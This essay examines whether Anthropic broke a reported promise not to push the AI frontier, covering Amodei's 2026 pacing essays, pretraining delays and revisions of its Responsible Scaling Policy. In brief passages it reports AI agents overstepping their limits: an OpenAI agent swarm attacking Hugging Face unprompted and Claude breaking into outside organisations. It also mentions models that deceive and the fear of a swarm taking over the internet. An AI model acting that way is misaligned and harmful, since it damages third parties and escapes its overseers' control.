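Mythos is the clearest recent case of Anthropic holding back a strong model. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended network that the UK AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability, according to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Anthropic did not open Mythos-class models to general users until June, so for about two months at least, most of the public could not use the model.

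The delay was costly for a company that sells access to its models. But it was much shorter than the delay for the first Claude, and people outside Anthropic knew what the model could do, so rivals could learn that such abilities were within reach. Amodei also defends the delay as a safety measure, whereas in 2023 Anthropic explained its decision to deploy Claude by pointing to how far public models had caught up.

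By autumn 2026 first place was changing hands within weeks. On 28 October, Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that Google had taken the lead with a model open only to selected users. By 18 November, when it published *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Neon. Fable 5.2 also scored 79% on the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, compared with Astra's 70.3%. Astra scored 100% when OpenAI used a test setup adapted to its own models. Mowshowitz reported these results in his November reviews of the two models.

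A company that takes first place, even narrowly, is not offering only second-best models. Fable 5.2 was less clearly a *meaningful* advance in Moskovitz's sense, since its lead may last only until the next release. But when the leading companies overtake each other every few weeks, small advances add up quickly, and each one gives the others a reason to respond. A limit applied to one launch at a time would do little to slow this cycle.

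Critics have complained about Anthropic's silence as well as its releases. *What could be more topical on the EAF* describes their complaint that the company itself said Claude 3 Opus and later systems advanced the frontier, without clearly acknowledging that its policy had changed. Anthropic replied in 2024 that it had no such policy to change. By 2026, Amodei was at least explaining why he wanted the company to be at the front.

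### Amodei's reply to Nathan Calvin

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic really was. He had been criticising its response to the leak of an AI bill it had drafted. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists his nine complaints, about half of which concern speed. Anthropic had its own chip design team and $500 billion in deals for computing power. It was spending heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and Claude was leading 26% of its AI development tasks. After a White House accord on advanced AI, the company had said that "you can't do safety from second place". Calvin also objected to the draft bill, to changes in the company's safety policies, and to a letter to Congress that blamed Claude's break-ins at outside organisations on a misconfiguration.

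Amodei replied at length that many of the things Calvin disliked followed from the race to the top, which he said had always been Anthropic's strategy. He said the forces behind it were "hugely more effective if the company practicing them is at the frontier". He treated the chips, the computing deals and the AI-assisted research as ordinary business that came before his call for a slowdown. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill, the letter and the remark about second place better.

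He also listed decisions that had been good for safety and expensive for the company, including support for SB 53, California's AI safety law, strict filters against biological weapons, the Mythos delay, and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. None of these decisions involved letting a rival go first. Mowshowitz agrees that they had substantial costs, but adds that in several cases other considerations, some of them not obvious to the public, forced the decision.

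Amodei said he had "learned repeatedly" that being at the frontier is an advantage. If he learned this through running Anthropic, he may have valued being there less in 2021 or 2022. That would fit the accounts of people who heard him speak against racing in those years. In that case, "always" would be true of the race to the top in general but misleading about Anthropic's intended place in it.

### How much does leading help?

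The case for leading depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by coming second, and the company has given different answers. The remark that upset Calvin implies that it would lose everything, while Amodei's reply to him implies that it would lose a great deal. In a footnote to his November essay, Amodei wrote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead, just not "quite as powerfully". He hasn't put a number on the loss. If Anthropic would keep 90% of its influence in second place, it should accept very little extra acceleration to be first, but leading could be worth a lot of acceleration if it would keep only 10%.

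Amodei says Anthropic influences other companies partly through recruiting. It has recruited thousands of people, and many came because of some responsible practice it was known for. Amodei asks these recruits to tell the companies they turned down that the practice was the reason. After a few have done so, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in it. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

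This is a plausible mechanism, and more specific than anything Anthropic published in 2023. But it relies on Anthropic winning recruits, which is different from having the best model. The two are connected because talented people like to work at the leading company, though a company slightly behind can presumably still hire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but worries that applicants will cite whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear, which could give other companies a false idea of what matters to recruits.

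Mowshowitz's larger objection is that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, so that it can also race to the top. Rivals then copy both races. He thinks the safety standards at Anthropic's "top" are still woefully inadequate, so spreading them isn't worth the extra speed, especially if Anthropic could spread them from second place. Mowshowitz says Amodei admits to this double race, but Amodei admits only that being ahead speeds up the field. He denies that the race to the top means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". The denial may describe his motives correctly, but rivals can't see Anthropic's motives and respond to its models.

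### The pacing essays

Amodei had called for the industry to slow down in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

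Amodei proposed that independent evaluators work inside each AI company with roughly the access of an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to accepting such evaluators. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

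He also said that slowing down made little sense when people proposed it in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared research on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Now that models can deceive people and carry out attacks, he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The concern behind the reported understanding was different, since someone can doubt that a pause in 2023 would have been useful and still think it wrong to speed up AI development in the meantime.

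In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei proposed enforcing pacing through laws that would let the government block training or deployment when a model reaches certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. He still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop advanced AI first. But he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

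### The November 2026 measures

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had decided on its own to delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could copy. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay could grow if progress by January was unsatisfactory. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that rumours of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated that weekend. The company had not confirmed them, and some experts thought they were overblown.

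Separately, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block dangerous requests. It had also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened its monitoring. Some press coverage confused the release pause with the training delay. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), for example, reported a six-week pause in the release of Anthropic's latest model. The six weeks apply to training a future model, and the release pause has no announced end date. Neither affects models already on sale, such as Fable 5.2. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted that the training delay doesn't affect existing models.

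Under the third measure, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make later models more capable, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Anthropic calls this an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The wording implies that Anthropic will keep training models that advance the frontier.

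Anthropic is also moving staff to alignment, security and similar work. It had already transferred dozens of technical employees indefinitely, and Amodei said more than 100 others would follow, including several senior leaders. Most of these people come from the teams that make its models more capable, so over time the moves could slow the company more than a six-week pause in pretraining would.

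### Was the delay substantial?

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead, the delay would use up almost half its lead, and its lead may be smaller. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects the company to be less than a month ahead when it most needs the time, in which case a six-week delay would be enough to lose first place.

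Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gets a much less impressive result. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he works, suggests that the pretraining delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous abilities by a median of only two to three days, though Lifland suspects this is slightly too low. The estimate is so small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Both Amodei and Lifland could be right, since Amodei's claim is about Anthropic's position among its competitors and Lifland's is about when the world gets dangerous AI.

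Lifland projects that the 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development. The wait applies to each new model, so its effects can accumulate. With the longer wait that Amodei wants in law, Lifland projects delays of about two months for AI research and three and a half to five months for white-collar work. He welcomes these steps but thinks they fall far short. He wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international agreement.

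Some people doubted that the delay was real. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether it might be "safety-washing". Anthropic could have just finished pretraining one generation of models and be moving on to the later stages of training anyway. Outsiders can't easily rule this out. Another commenter thought Amodei had made the claim so publicly that an employee would expose him if it were false. Investors did not seem worried, since the shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. They may have thought the delay too short to matter, or liked the caution.

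The best defence in that discussion was that Anthropic can consistently ask everyone to slow down and still not stop on its own. The commenter imagined an 80% chance that things go well if Anthropic builds the most advanced AI quickly, and a 60% chance if somebody else does. If Anthropic has an even chance of getting there first, the overall chance of a good outcome is 70% with Anthropic in the race and 60% without it. But this assumes that Anthropic's presence doesn't make the race more dangerous. If the extra competition lowers the chance of a good outcome by more than ten percentage points, whoever wins, the world would be better off without Anthropic in the race.

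Several critics think Anthropic's behaviour doesn't match its warnings. The Center for AI Safety, whose board included Jaan Tallinn in 2023, promoted a statement the day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The statement's signatories complained that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI "yet races to build it first" (quoted in Center for AI Safety, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company*, 2026). So8res, in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), is less sure that it is always wrong to build dangerous technology because you expect to do it more safely than others. But he thinks anyone who does so must also do everything possible to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. Amodei's second essay, published eleven days later, partly meets this demand by proposing laws that would also bind Anthropic.

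### How this differs from never leading

The reported understanding and the November measures both involve waiting, but for different things:

| | What it restricts | What ends the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern's version of the understanding | Releasing Anthropic's best models | A rival releases something better |
| Moskovitz's version | Launches that meaningfully advance the frontier | He didn't say |
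| Pretraining delay | Training the next model | January 2027, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied |
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Anthropic thinks its misuse classifiers are good enough |
| 14-day trial | Using a new model to improve later ones | Two weeks pass |

The new measures go further than Gwern's version in one way. His limited only releases, whereas Anthropic has now delayed training and restricted its own use of new models. Those limits matter more in 2026 than they would have in 2022, because a strong private model can now do much of the work of building the next one.

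But none of the new measures depends on what rivals have released. If Anthropic improves its classifiers before anyone overtakes Fable 5.2, it can release a better model and extend its lead. If OpenAI or Google gets ahead first, Anthropic will temporarily be in second place, where Gwern thought it had always planned to be.

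## Was there a promise, and was it broken?

Anthropic's public models now compete to be the best available, so the company no longer behaves as Moskovitz and Gwern say they expected. But companies often change their plans, and usually nobody accuses them of breaking their word. Whether the accusation is fair here depends on what kind of statement Dario Amodei made to the two men and on what Anthropic told people after its plans changed.

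### Plans, policies and promises

A remark about holding models back could be a forecast, a description of present strategy, a policy or a promise. Each leaves the speaker with different obligations. The examples in this table are invented:

| Kind of statement | Example | What Anthropic would owe when its plans changed |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "We'll probably be a bit behind OpenAI" | Nothing, if Amodei believed it when he said it |
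| Present strategy | "We're keeping our best models private for now" | An honest answer to anyone who asks, and perhaps a warning to people it knows are relying on the strategy |
| Policy that may change | "Our rule is to let others release first" | Following the rule until it changes, and telling people when it does |
| Promise | "You have my word that we won't lead with a launch" | Keeping it, or asking the people it promised to let it off |

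Anthropic would have been free to change a policy on its own, but not a promise. Moskovitz's word, "commitment", suggests a promise, while Gwern described a policy. If Gwern's description is more accurate, Anthropic was free to start competing for the lead but should have told people it was doing so.

One defender wrote that it is often hard to tell current intentions from commitments that extreme events might override, or from solemn vows. ChatGPT's success could easily count as an extreme event for a company that had planned for a quieter market. Someone else wanted AI companies to make more "changeable commitments", which they would follow until they announced a change.

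### Did the investor deck contradict what backers heard?

Some critics think Anthropic's 2023 pitch deck shows that Amodei lied to somebody. In the March 2024 LessWrong discussion *Anthropic release Claude 3 claims greater than GPT 4*, one of them argued that if Amodei told investors he hoped for an insurmountable lead, but told Moskovitz and others he was committed to avoiding any meaningful lead, he must have lied to one group or the other.

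Gwern again answered that Anthropic could keep rivals from catching up by holding its best models in reserve. He compared this to the chipmakers Intel and AMD, which had large profit margins because a serious challenger risked provoking them into releasing improvements they had saved up.

This can work even if newcomers aren't sure that the leaders would respond. Suppose a rival model costs $10 billion to develop and would earn $15 billion if the leaders did nothing, but nothing if they released their reserves. The newcomer would need a two-in-three chance of the leaders doing nothing just to break even on average. Anthropic could take part without breaking Gwern's rule if it only caught up with a newcomer that had already released the best public model. It would have to leave overtaking the newcomer to the other leading company.

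The critic still doubted that investors would pay billions for a permanent second place. Amodei's account of his talks with investors weakens this objection a little. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2023, he said that every traditional investor looked at the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body meant to represent the public's interest in Anthropic's decisions. Some feared it could turn the company against its shareholders, so he had to discuss with investors what Anthropic might do against their interests. People who invested after that conversation might also have accepted slower releases. But he gave no examples of what Anthropic might do, so it isn't clear that he and the investors ever discussed staying in second place.

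Another defence is that Anthropic may have exaggerated its plans in the deck. One commenter thought it best for Anthropic to pitch aggressive plans in private, because this drew money away from more dangerous companies, and said that start-ups routinely oversell to venture capitalists. The critic doubted that this had made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, and thought that promising investors an uncatchable lead while planning not to take one might be fraud. The commenter then agreed that most of the money would not have gone to OpenAI. This defence does little to show that Amodei was honest, since it assumes that he misled the later investors rather than the early backers.

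There is also a simpler way out: Amodei could have described his plans honestly both times if they had changed in between.

### Did the strategy change after ChatGPT?

Much of the record fits Anthropic changing course in late 2022 or early 2023. Anthropic was keeping its first Claude private when Gwern and Amodei talked, but by April 2023 it was deploying Claude and seeking billions of dollars to build something much stronger. Claude 2 lagged behind GPT-4 that summer, but this is weak evidence either way, because Anthropic may have chosen to stay behind or may have wanted to lead but not yet been able to.

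Amodei came close to confirming the change in the August 2023 interview. Dwarkesh Patel asked about Anthropic's contribution to the industry's growth and whether it was drawing more attention to AI. Amodei said the downsides were "not zero", and that weighing them against the benefits "causes you to have different strategies at different times". Later he said that if staying on the frontier cost too much, Anthropic shouldn't do it, though he doubted that research on weaker models would achieve much. He was already using the phrase "race to the top", and gave it as a reason the trade-offs of being on the frontier were better than they looked.

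After this interview, it is hard to accuse Amodei of simply hiding the change, but he didn't clearly announce it either. He didn't say what the earlier strategy had been or whether it had limited releases, so someone who had heard about such limits in private could not tell whether they still applied. Staying on the frontier can also mean keeping level with rivals, which Moskovitz's version allowed.

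A month later Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the Claude 3 discussion, one defender said the policy had made clear that the company would go no faster than its safety measures allowed but was otherwise fine with pushing the frontier. A critic replied that the wording fitted either reading. The critic had believed at the time that Anthropic was committed to restraint, and so took the policy to describe how the company would scale responsibly while staying at or behind the frontier. The critic argued that a policy announcing a change would have needed to mention the old position.

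The Claude 3 announcement argued openly for being at the frontier, but it also didn't mention an earlier view. Three months later, the post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* described restraint as "definitely Anthropic's vibe around 2022", but not a hard public commitment. It said Anthropic might reasonably not feel bound by that, but it was disappointing that the company still hadn't cleared up the confusion.

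### What employees said when asked

Anthropic's employees have mostly denied that there was an explicit commitment, but they have said much less about how Moskovitz came to believe there was one. Evan Hubinger attributed the belief to miscommunication. When another forum member asked whether he had checked with the company's leaders what they had told different groups of people, Hubinger said he wasn't particularly concerned. The same person had already asked him privately to get better confirmation, without success. Hubinger may well be right, but Amodei's own recollection of the conversation with Moskovitz would have been better evidence.

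The forum writer who had raised Moskovitz's belief with employees at a social event later regretted letting them change the subject, because he thought the issue was extremely important. Employees also told him that staff had asked Amodei probing questions in meetings and Slack channels and found his answers compelling, so Amodei may have explained himself inside the company. The writer warned employees not to rely too much on feeling reassured, since Moskovitz had presumably felt reassured too.

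Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works on alignment at Anthropic, replied in late 2025 to Mikhail Samin's critique as a whole. He said he had a lot of non-public information that pointed in very different directions, and that several of the claims came from people he knew to have lied about Anthropic. He also said he keeps a written list of things that would make him resign in protest. Someone objected that readers could not evaluate any of this and that he was asking them to defer to his judgement. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to Samin's anonymous sources. Hatfield-Dodds has also said that his colleagues say so little in public because it is exhausting and because people treat anyone who misremembers something as a liar.

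When the company itself reportedly denied in 2024 that it had a policy of restraint, it didn't explain the 2022 conversations either.

### Six explanations

The writer who regretted dropping the subject, apparently Raymond Arnold of the LessWrong team, listed six possible explanations, which Samin reproduced. Moskovitz and Gwern may have read too much into what Amodei told them, or Amodei may have been unclear, changed his mind, been deliberately vague, lied, or misled himself. Several of these could be true at once.

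Notes showing that Amodei hedged his remarks would support the idea that the listeners read too much into them. He did hedge in public, and Hubinger came away from his own talks with senior staff with a much looser impression. One defender argues that people on LessWrong tend to treat statements as firmer commitments than the speakers intended. Another commenter thought they were so afraid of an AI race that they jumped to the conclusion they wanted. Critics answer that Moskovitz and Gwern are very different people who came away with much the same idea. That agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because people who formed no such impression had little reason to report it. If one listener in twenty reads too much into such remarks, and Amodei had fifty such conversations, two or three people would end up believing in a commitment. Still, over-reading explains why the limit seemed so firm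 to Moskovitz and Gwern better than it explains why both heard about a limit on releases in particular.

Amodei was very probably unclear. A recording that reasonable people interpreted differently would prove it, and his public remarks in 2022 nearly do, because listeners with different hopes could easily interpret them differently. Arnold thinks that being unclear even by accident would be serious, because Amodei was raising huge sums to build a technology that was likely to be dangerous.

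Plans written before and after ChatGPT would show whether Amodei changed his mind. Without them, the best evidence is his remark about different strategies at different times and the delay of the first Claude, which suggests the earlier intention was real. Arnold says an explicit change of mind would make this more like a broken commitment, and later denials more like lies. But that is true only if Amodei made a commitment, and employees who weren't present could deny it in good faith.

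Deliberate vagueness is harder to assess. The best proof would be a message showing that Amodei knew what Moskovitz believed and chose his words to keep him believing it. The public record shows that different people got different impressions and that Anthropic probably benefited, because engineers worried about safety would rather work for a company that isn't racing. One critic found it implausible that Anthropic didn't know what people believed. But Hubinger had barely heard of the belief before Claude 3, despite talking regularly to senior staff, so some of Anthropic's leaders may not have known about it. The company's silence after March 2024 can't be explained that way, because its own employees were by then discussing the belief in public.

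To show that Amodei lied, critics would need evidence that he already intended to push the frontier when he told people he wouldn't, and they have not produced any. The deck came after Gwern's conversation and concerned training. Anthropic was also giving up a chance to launch Claude at the time, which would be strange if its talk of restraint was a lie. This argument is weaker in Moskovitz's case because that conversation is undated.

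Amodei may instead have misled himself by sincerely expecting Anthropic to show restraint when it was never likely to. Confident private notes about waiting for rivals, alongside budgets that depended on having the best product, would be good evidence of that. One AI safety researcher concluded that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently bad at predicting their own behaviour. The researcher thinks it was probably good that Anthropic pushed the frontier, so the criticism is not just disappointment with the result. But failing to foresee what ChatGPT would do to the market isn't self-deception, and few people in 2022 foresaw it.

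Most likely, Amodei really intended to hold back in 2022, described that intention loosely enough that some listeners took it for something firmer, and gave it up when the market changed. He may have fooled himself about how long it could last. He may have been vague on purpose, but that is unproven, and the claim that he lied has the least support. If this account is right, nobody has shown that Anthropic broke a promise. A broken promise remains possible given Moskovitz's testimony, because he was in the conversation and the employees who deny a commitment apparently were not.

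### Does it matter if there was no promise?

Some defenders think the complaint has little merit if Anthropic made no promise. One wrote that people who formed strong expectations from a couple of private impressions and a line in a blog post had only themselves to blame. He would have liked Anthropic to clarify what happened, but didn't blame it for staying silent when people had been so hostile about the information it did release. He has a point, because companies will stop talking about their plans if critics treat every abandoned plan as a betrayal.

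But a backer who mistakes a plan for a promise can easily make the wrong decision. In the earlier example, Anthropic's benefits are worth three months of extra preparation for dangerous AI. The company brings such AI forward by one month if it holds back and by six months if it doesn't. A backer who sees a 90% chance of restraint expects a speedup of 1.5 months, so Anthropic is worth supporting. At 40%, the expected speedup is four months, and Anthropic does more harm than good. The break-even point is 60%. A promise from someone trustworthy might justify an estimate of 90%, but a current plan in a fast-moving market might not even justify 60%.

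If Amodei knew that people were supporting Anthropic because they expected restraint, he owed it to them to say so when the plan changed, even if he had never owed them restraint. He owed much less to strangers who had heard a rumour.

Anthropic could also easily have issued a correction. One commenter suggested that it could have apologised for a misunderstanding and explained how it would avoid another, or said that it had meant to hold back and explained what changed its mind. A critic would have been much less unhappy if the company had said bluntly that nothing its employees say, including the chief executive, is binding unless it is in writing on its website. Gwern instead seems to have found out from the launch of Claude 3.

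## Did the Responsible Scaling Policy bind Anthropic?

Anthropic eventually put some limits on itself in writing when it published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) on 19 September 2023. Some employees later pointed to the RSP as the company's real commitment when people asked about the older understanding. The policy changed how Anthropic worked, but it never limited how far ahead of its rivals the company could get. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the policy's promise to pause, which had never led to a pause.

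### How the first version worked

The RSP was a set of if-then rules requiring Anthropic to have matching safeguards in place if a model became capable of certain kinds of serious harm. Anthropic called the sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels (ASLs). A model that could help people make biological weapons, for example, would need ASL-3 safeguards, which make a model harder to misuse and its weights harder to steal. According to its announcement of the policy's third version (Anthropic, 2026), the company defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

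Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months, which was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of the threshold. If the safeguards weren't ready in time, the company would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" until they were.

The RSP's rules depended on how dangerous a model was, not on whether it was better than other companies' models. Suppose the best public model scores 80 on some test and Anthropic has one that scores 95. Under the RSP, Anthropic could release it at once if its safeguards were good enough, but under Gwern's version of the understanding it could not. Gwern's version would allow the release of a model that scored 70, but the RSP would block it if the model could help with biological weapons and lacked the right safeguards. So a company could follow the RSP fully and still push the frontier with every release.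 In practice the policy would have restricted the leading company most, since the leader usually reaches each threshold first.

In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that policies against deploying dangerous models may also need to address how quickly AI development proceeds, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Bound to the mast

The best evidence that the RSP replaced the reported understanding comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong. In a comment on version 3.0, he wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy "binds them to a mast", as Odysseus had his crew tie him up so he couldn't follow the Sirens. He had been asking them about what he saw as a broken promise not to advance AI capabilities. Many disputed that Anthropic had broken such a promise. As he remembers it, they said any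 promises about capabilities had been vague, but the RSP was explicit and he should hold the company to it.

Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quotes part of this comment and a similar recollection from Ruben Bloom, who has also worked on LessWrong. Bloom says that in 2022 employees gave him "Anthropic commits to not push the frontier" as a reason to worry less. After the company abandoned that, he says, the reason became the RSP. This is further evidence that some people at Anthropic talked about a commitment in 2022, though Bloom names nobody and was recalling conversations about four years old.

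Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, largely agrees with the company's critics Habryka and Bloom about the RSP. He wrote that much of the first version's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the company now takes. He thinks this showed poor judgement and counts himself among those who acted poorly. Habryka makes an exception for Holden Karnofsky, whose comments on the subject he found clear and consistent over time.

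### The revisions before 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three times before the major rewrite. The table gives the main changes to its commitments.

| Version | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Anthropic might loosen its limits in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer close to causing a global catastrophe | It might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones |
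| 2.1, March 2025 | Define the tests for the next safety level by the time it develops models at the current one | Reconsider all the thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards |
| 2.2, May 2025 | ASL-3 security need not stop "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | It need not stop sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Pause if the required safeguards aren't ready | No general promise to pause |

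Anthropic dropped another commitment with less notice. In the first version of the policy, it said it would plan for a pause, including by managing its finances so that it could afford one. That commitment is missing from version 3.0, and the changelog, Anthropic's published list of revisions, doesn't mention its removal. The entry for version 2.0 covers only the "most notable" changes, so Anthropic may have considered this one minor, but pausing is much harder for a company that hasn't budgeted for it.

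Version 2.0 broadened the escape clause, which was probably the most important of the early revisions. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment for the Centre for the Governance of AI that gives their own views, Williams and Freund point out that the broader clause made all of Anthropic's commitments conditional in principle. If Anthropic used the clause, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk, including the risk from its own systems, and press the US government to act.

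Some critics say Anthropic dropped its rule on defining the next safety level in October 2024, but Anthropic records the change under version 2.1, of March 2025. Evan Hubinger had cited the rule when he defended the policy against a critic, because it required Anthropic to set out the next conditions for halting before it reached them. Anthropic says it dropped the rule because dangerous abilities don't naturally arrive in discrete levels. On its public page of updates, Anthropic described version 2.1 as "minor updates" and mentioned the new rule but not the removal of the old one.

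Anthropic made the change on insiders in the same month that it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. A state-compromised insider is an employee whom a government has recruited or coerced. Anthropic argued that the threat it cared about was many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model to ignore its safeguards) than through theft. It added that few employees could steal a model anyway. This may well be right, but a standard doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can narrow it in the month it first has to meet it.

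Anthropic also admitted in October 2024 that it had broken the letter of the policy in small ways. One round of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out everything a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It promised to track compliance better and doubled the interval between tests to six months, partly to avoid rushed work.

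### What replaced the pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the RSP "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. That language is gone from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists the safeguards it thinks the whole industry should adopt and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards that it could weaken if rivals were careless, but now it starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if its rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

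Anthropic did not weaken the safeguards it already had, and it still promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The main loss is in security for future models, which the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect against theft by governments. That protection is now only a recommendation to the industry.

Three new mechanisms partly make up for this:

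- **Roadmaps** list safety goals that Anthropic wants to be "ambitious, yet achievable". The company reports on whether it meets them but says they are not hard commitments.
- **Risk Reports**, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some that it uses only internally. Anthropic must explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks.
- **External review** lets outside experts see a nearly complete Risk Report and publish their criticisms. It is compulsory only when the report covers a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could fit two years of AI progress into one, and leaves out important information.

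The roadmap has produced some results. One goal was to build a system that could find jailbreaks in Anthropic's weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that Anthropic finished this on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Anthropic judged for itself whether it had met the goal, but the goal was specific enough that missing it would have been embarrassing.

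The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a Risk Report is good enough and whether to go ahead. If an important part of the case for going ahead is that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

An appendix still commits Anthropic to delay in two cases, both of which depend on competitors. If Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that nobody else will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It can stop waiting once it no longer has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will delay until it is at least as safe as they are. This second commitment doesn't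 apply if even one of those competitors can't make the argument. If a rival adopts a better safeguard at a comparable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The promise about a clear lead covers what Anthropic will do once it is far ahead, so it is almost the reverse of the reported understanding. It would rarely apply in a race as close as the one in late 2026.

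### The case for the change

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models. He said it didn't make sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and denied that this was a U-turn. The company's official argument is similarly that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

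Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, has made the fullest case for it. In 2023 he helped METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, develop the idea of responsible scaling policies. He says he never saw a voluntary pause as a core goal. He wanted the policies to push companies to work on safeguards, give governments practices they could later require, and build agreement about the risks. METR suggested from the start that the policies include an escape clause in case other companies rushed ahead.

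He thinks the old policy worked when its targets were hard but achievable. Making a model resist jailbreaks takes cooperation from many teams with other priorities, and he doubts that Anthropic would have achieved as much without the RSP. So the policy had some force inside the company, though nobody outside could compel Anthropic to follow it.

But people generally understood the higher safety levels to require protection against theft by governments, and Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well need it within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build such protection in time without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it to a similar degree. The research organisation RAND had found that the highest level of security was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

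Karnofsky also argues that rules with such severe consequences distort judgement. If Anthropic's staff think there is an even chance that a new model has crossed a threshold, but saying so could stop the company for years, they will be under great pressure to find reasons why it hasn't. A policy without that penalty makes it easier to report the danger honestly. There is some evidence that this was becoming a problem. Two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for automating entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and more subjective than it would like.

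He also doesn't think a pause would have worked as a warning. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected it to make Anthropic look deluded and encourage its competitors. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't trust anyone to define them well in advance.

Karnofsky says that Anthropic always meant to revise the policy. He expected major changes to such a new kind of document and thinks people should judge each one on its merits. He began pushing for this revision in February 2025, and it took a year, so he doesn't accept that Anthropic can revise the policy whenever it likes. But he wishes the original had not sounded so much like a unilateral commitment. One commenter complained that others were failing to mention Karnofsky's financial stake in the company.

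These are good reasons to change the old policy, but they are a weaker reply to the complaint about broken promises, because a slow and difficult process for changing a promise doesn't give the people who relied on it any say. The old policy also had an escape clause for the situation Kaplan described. Karnofsky concedes that waiting until Anthropic needed the clause would not obviously have been wrong. Williams and Freund think dropping the commitment openly was better, because the clause would have tempted the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot.

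### Who relied on the old policy?
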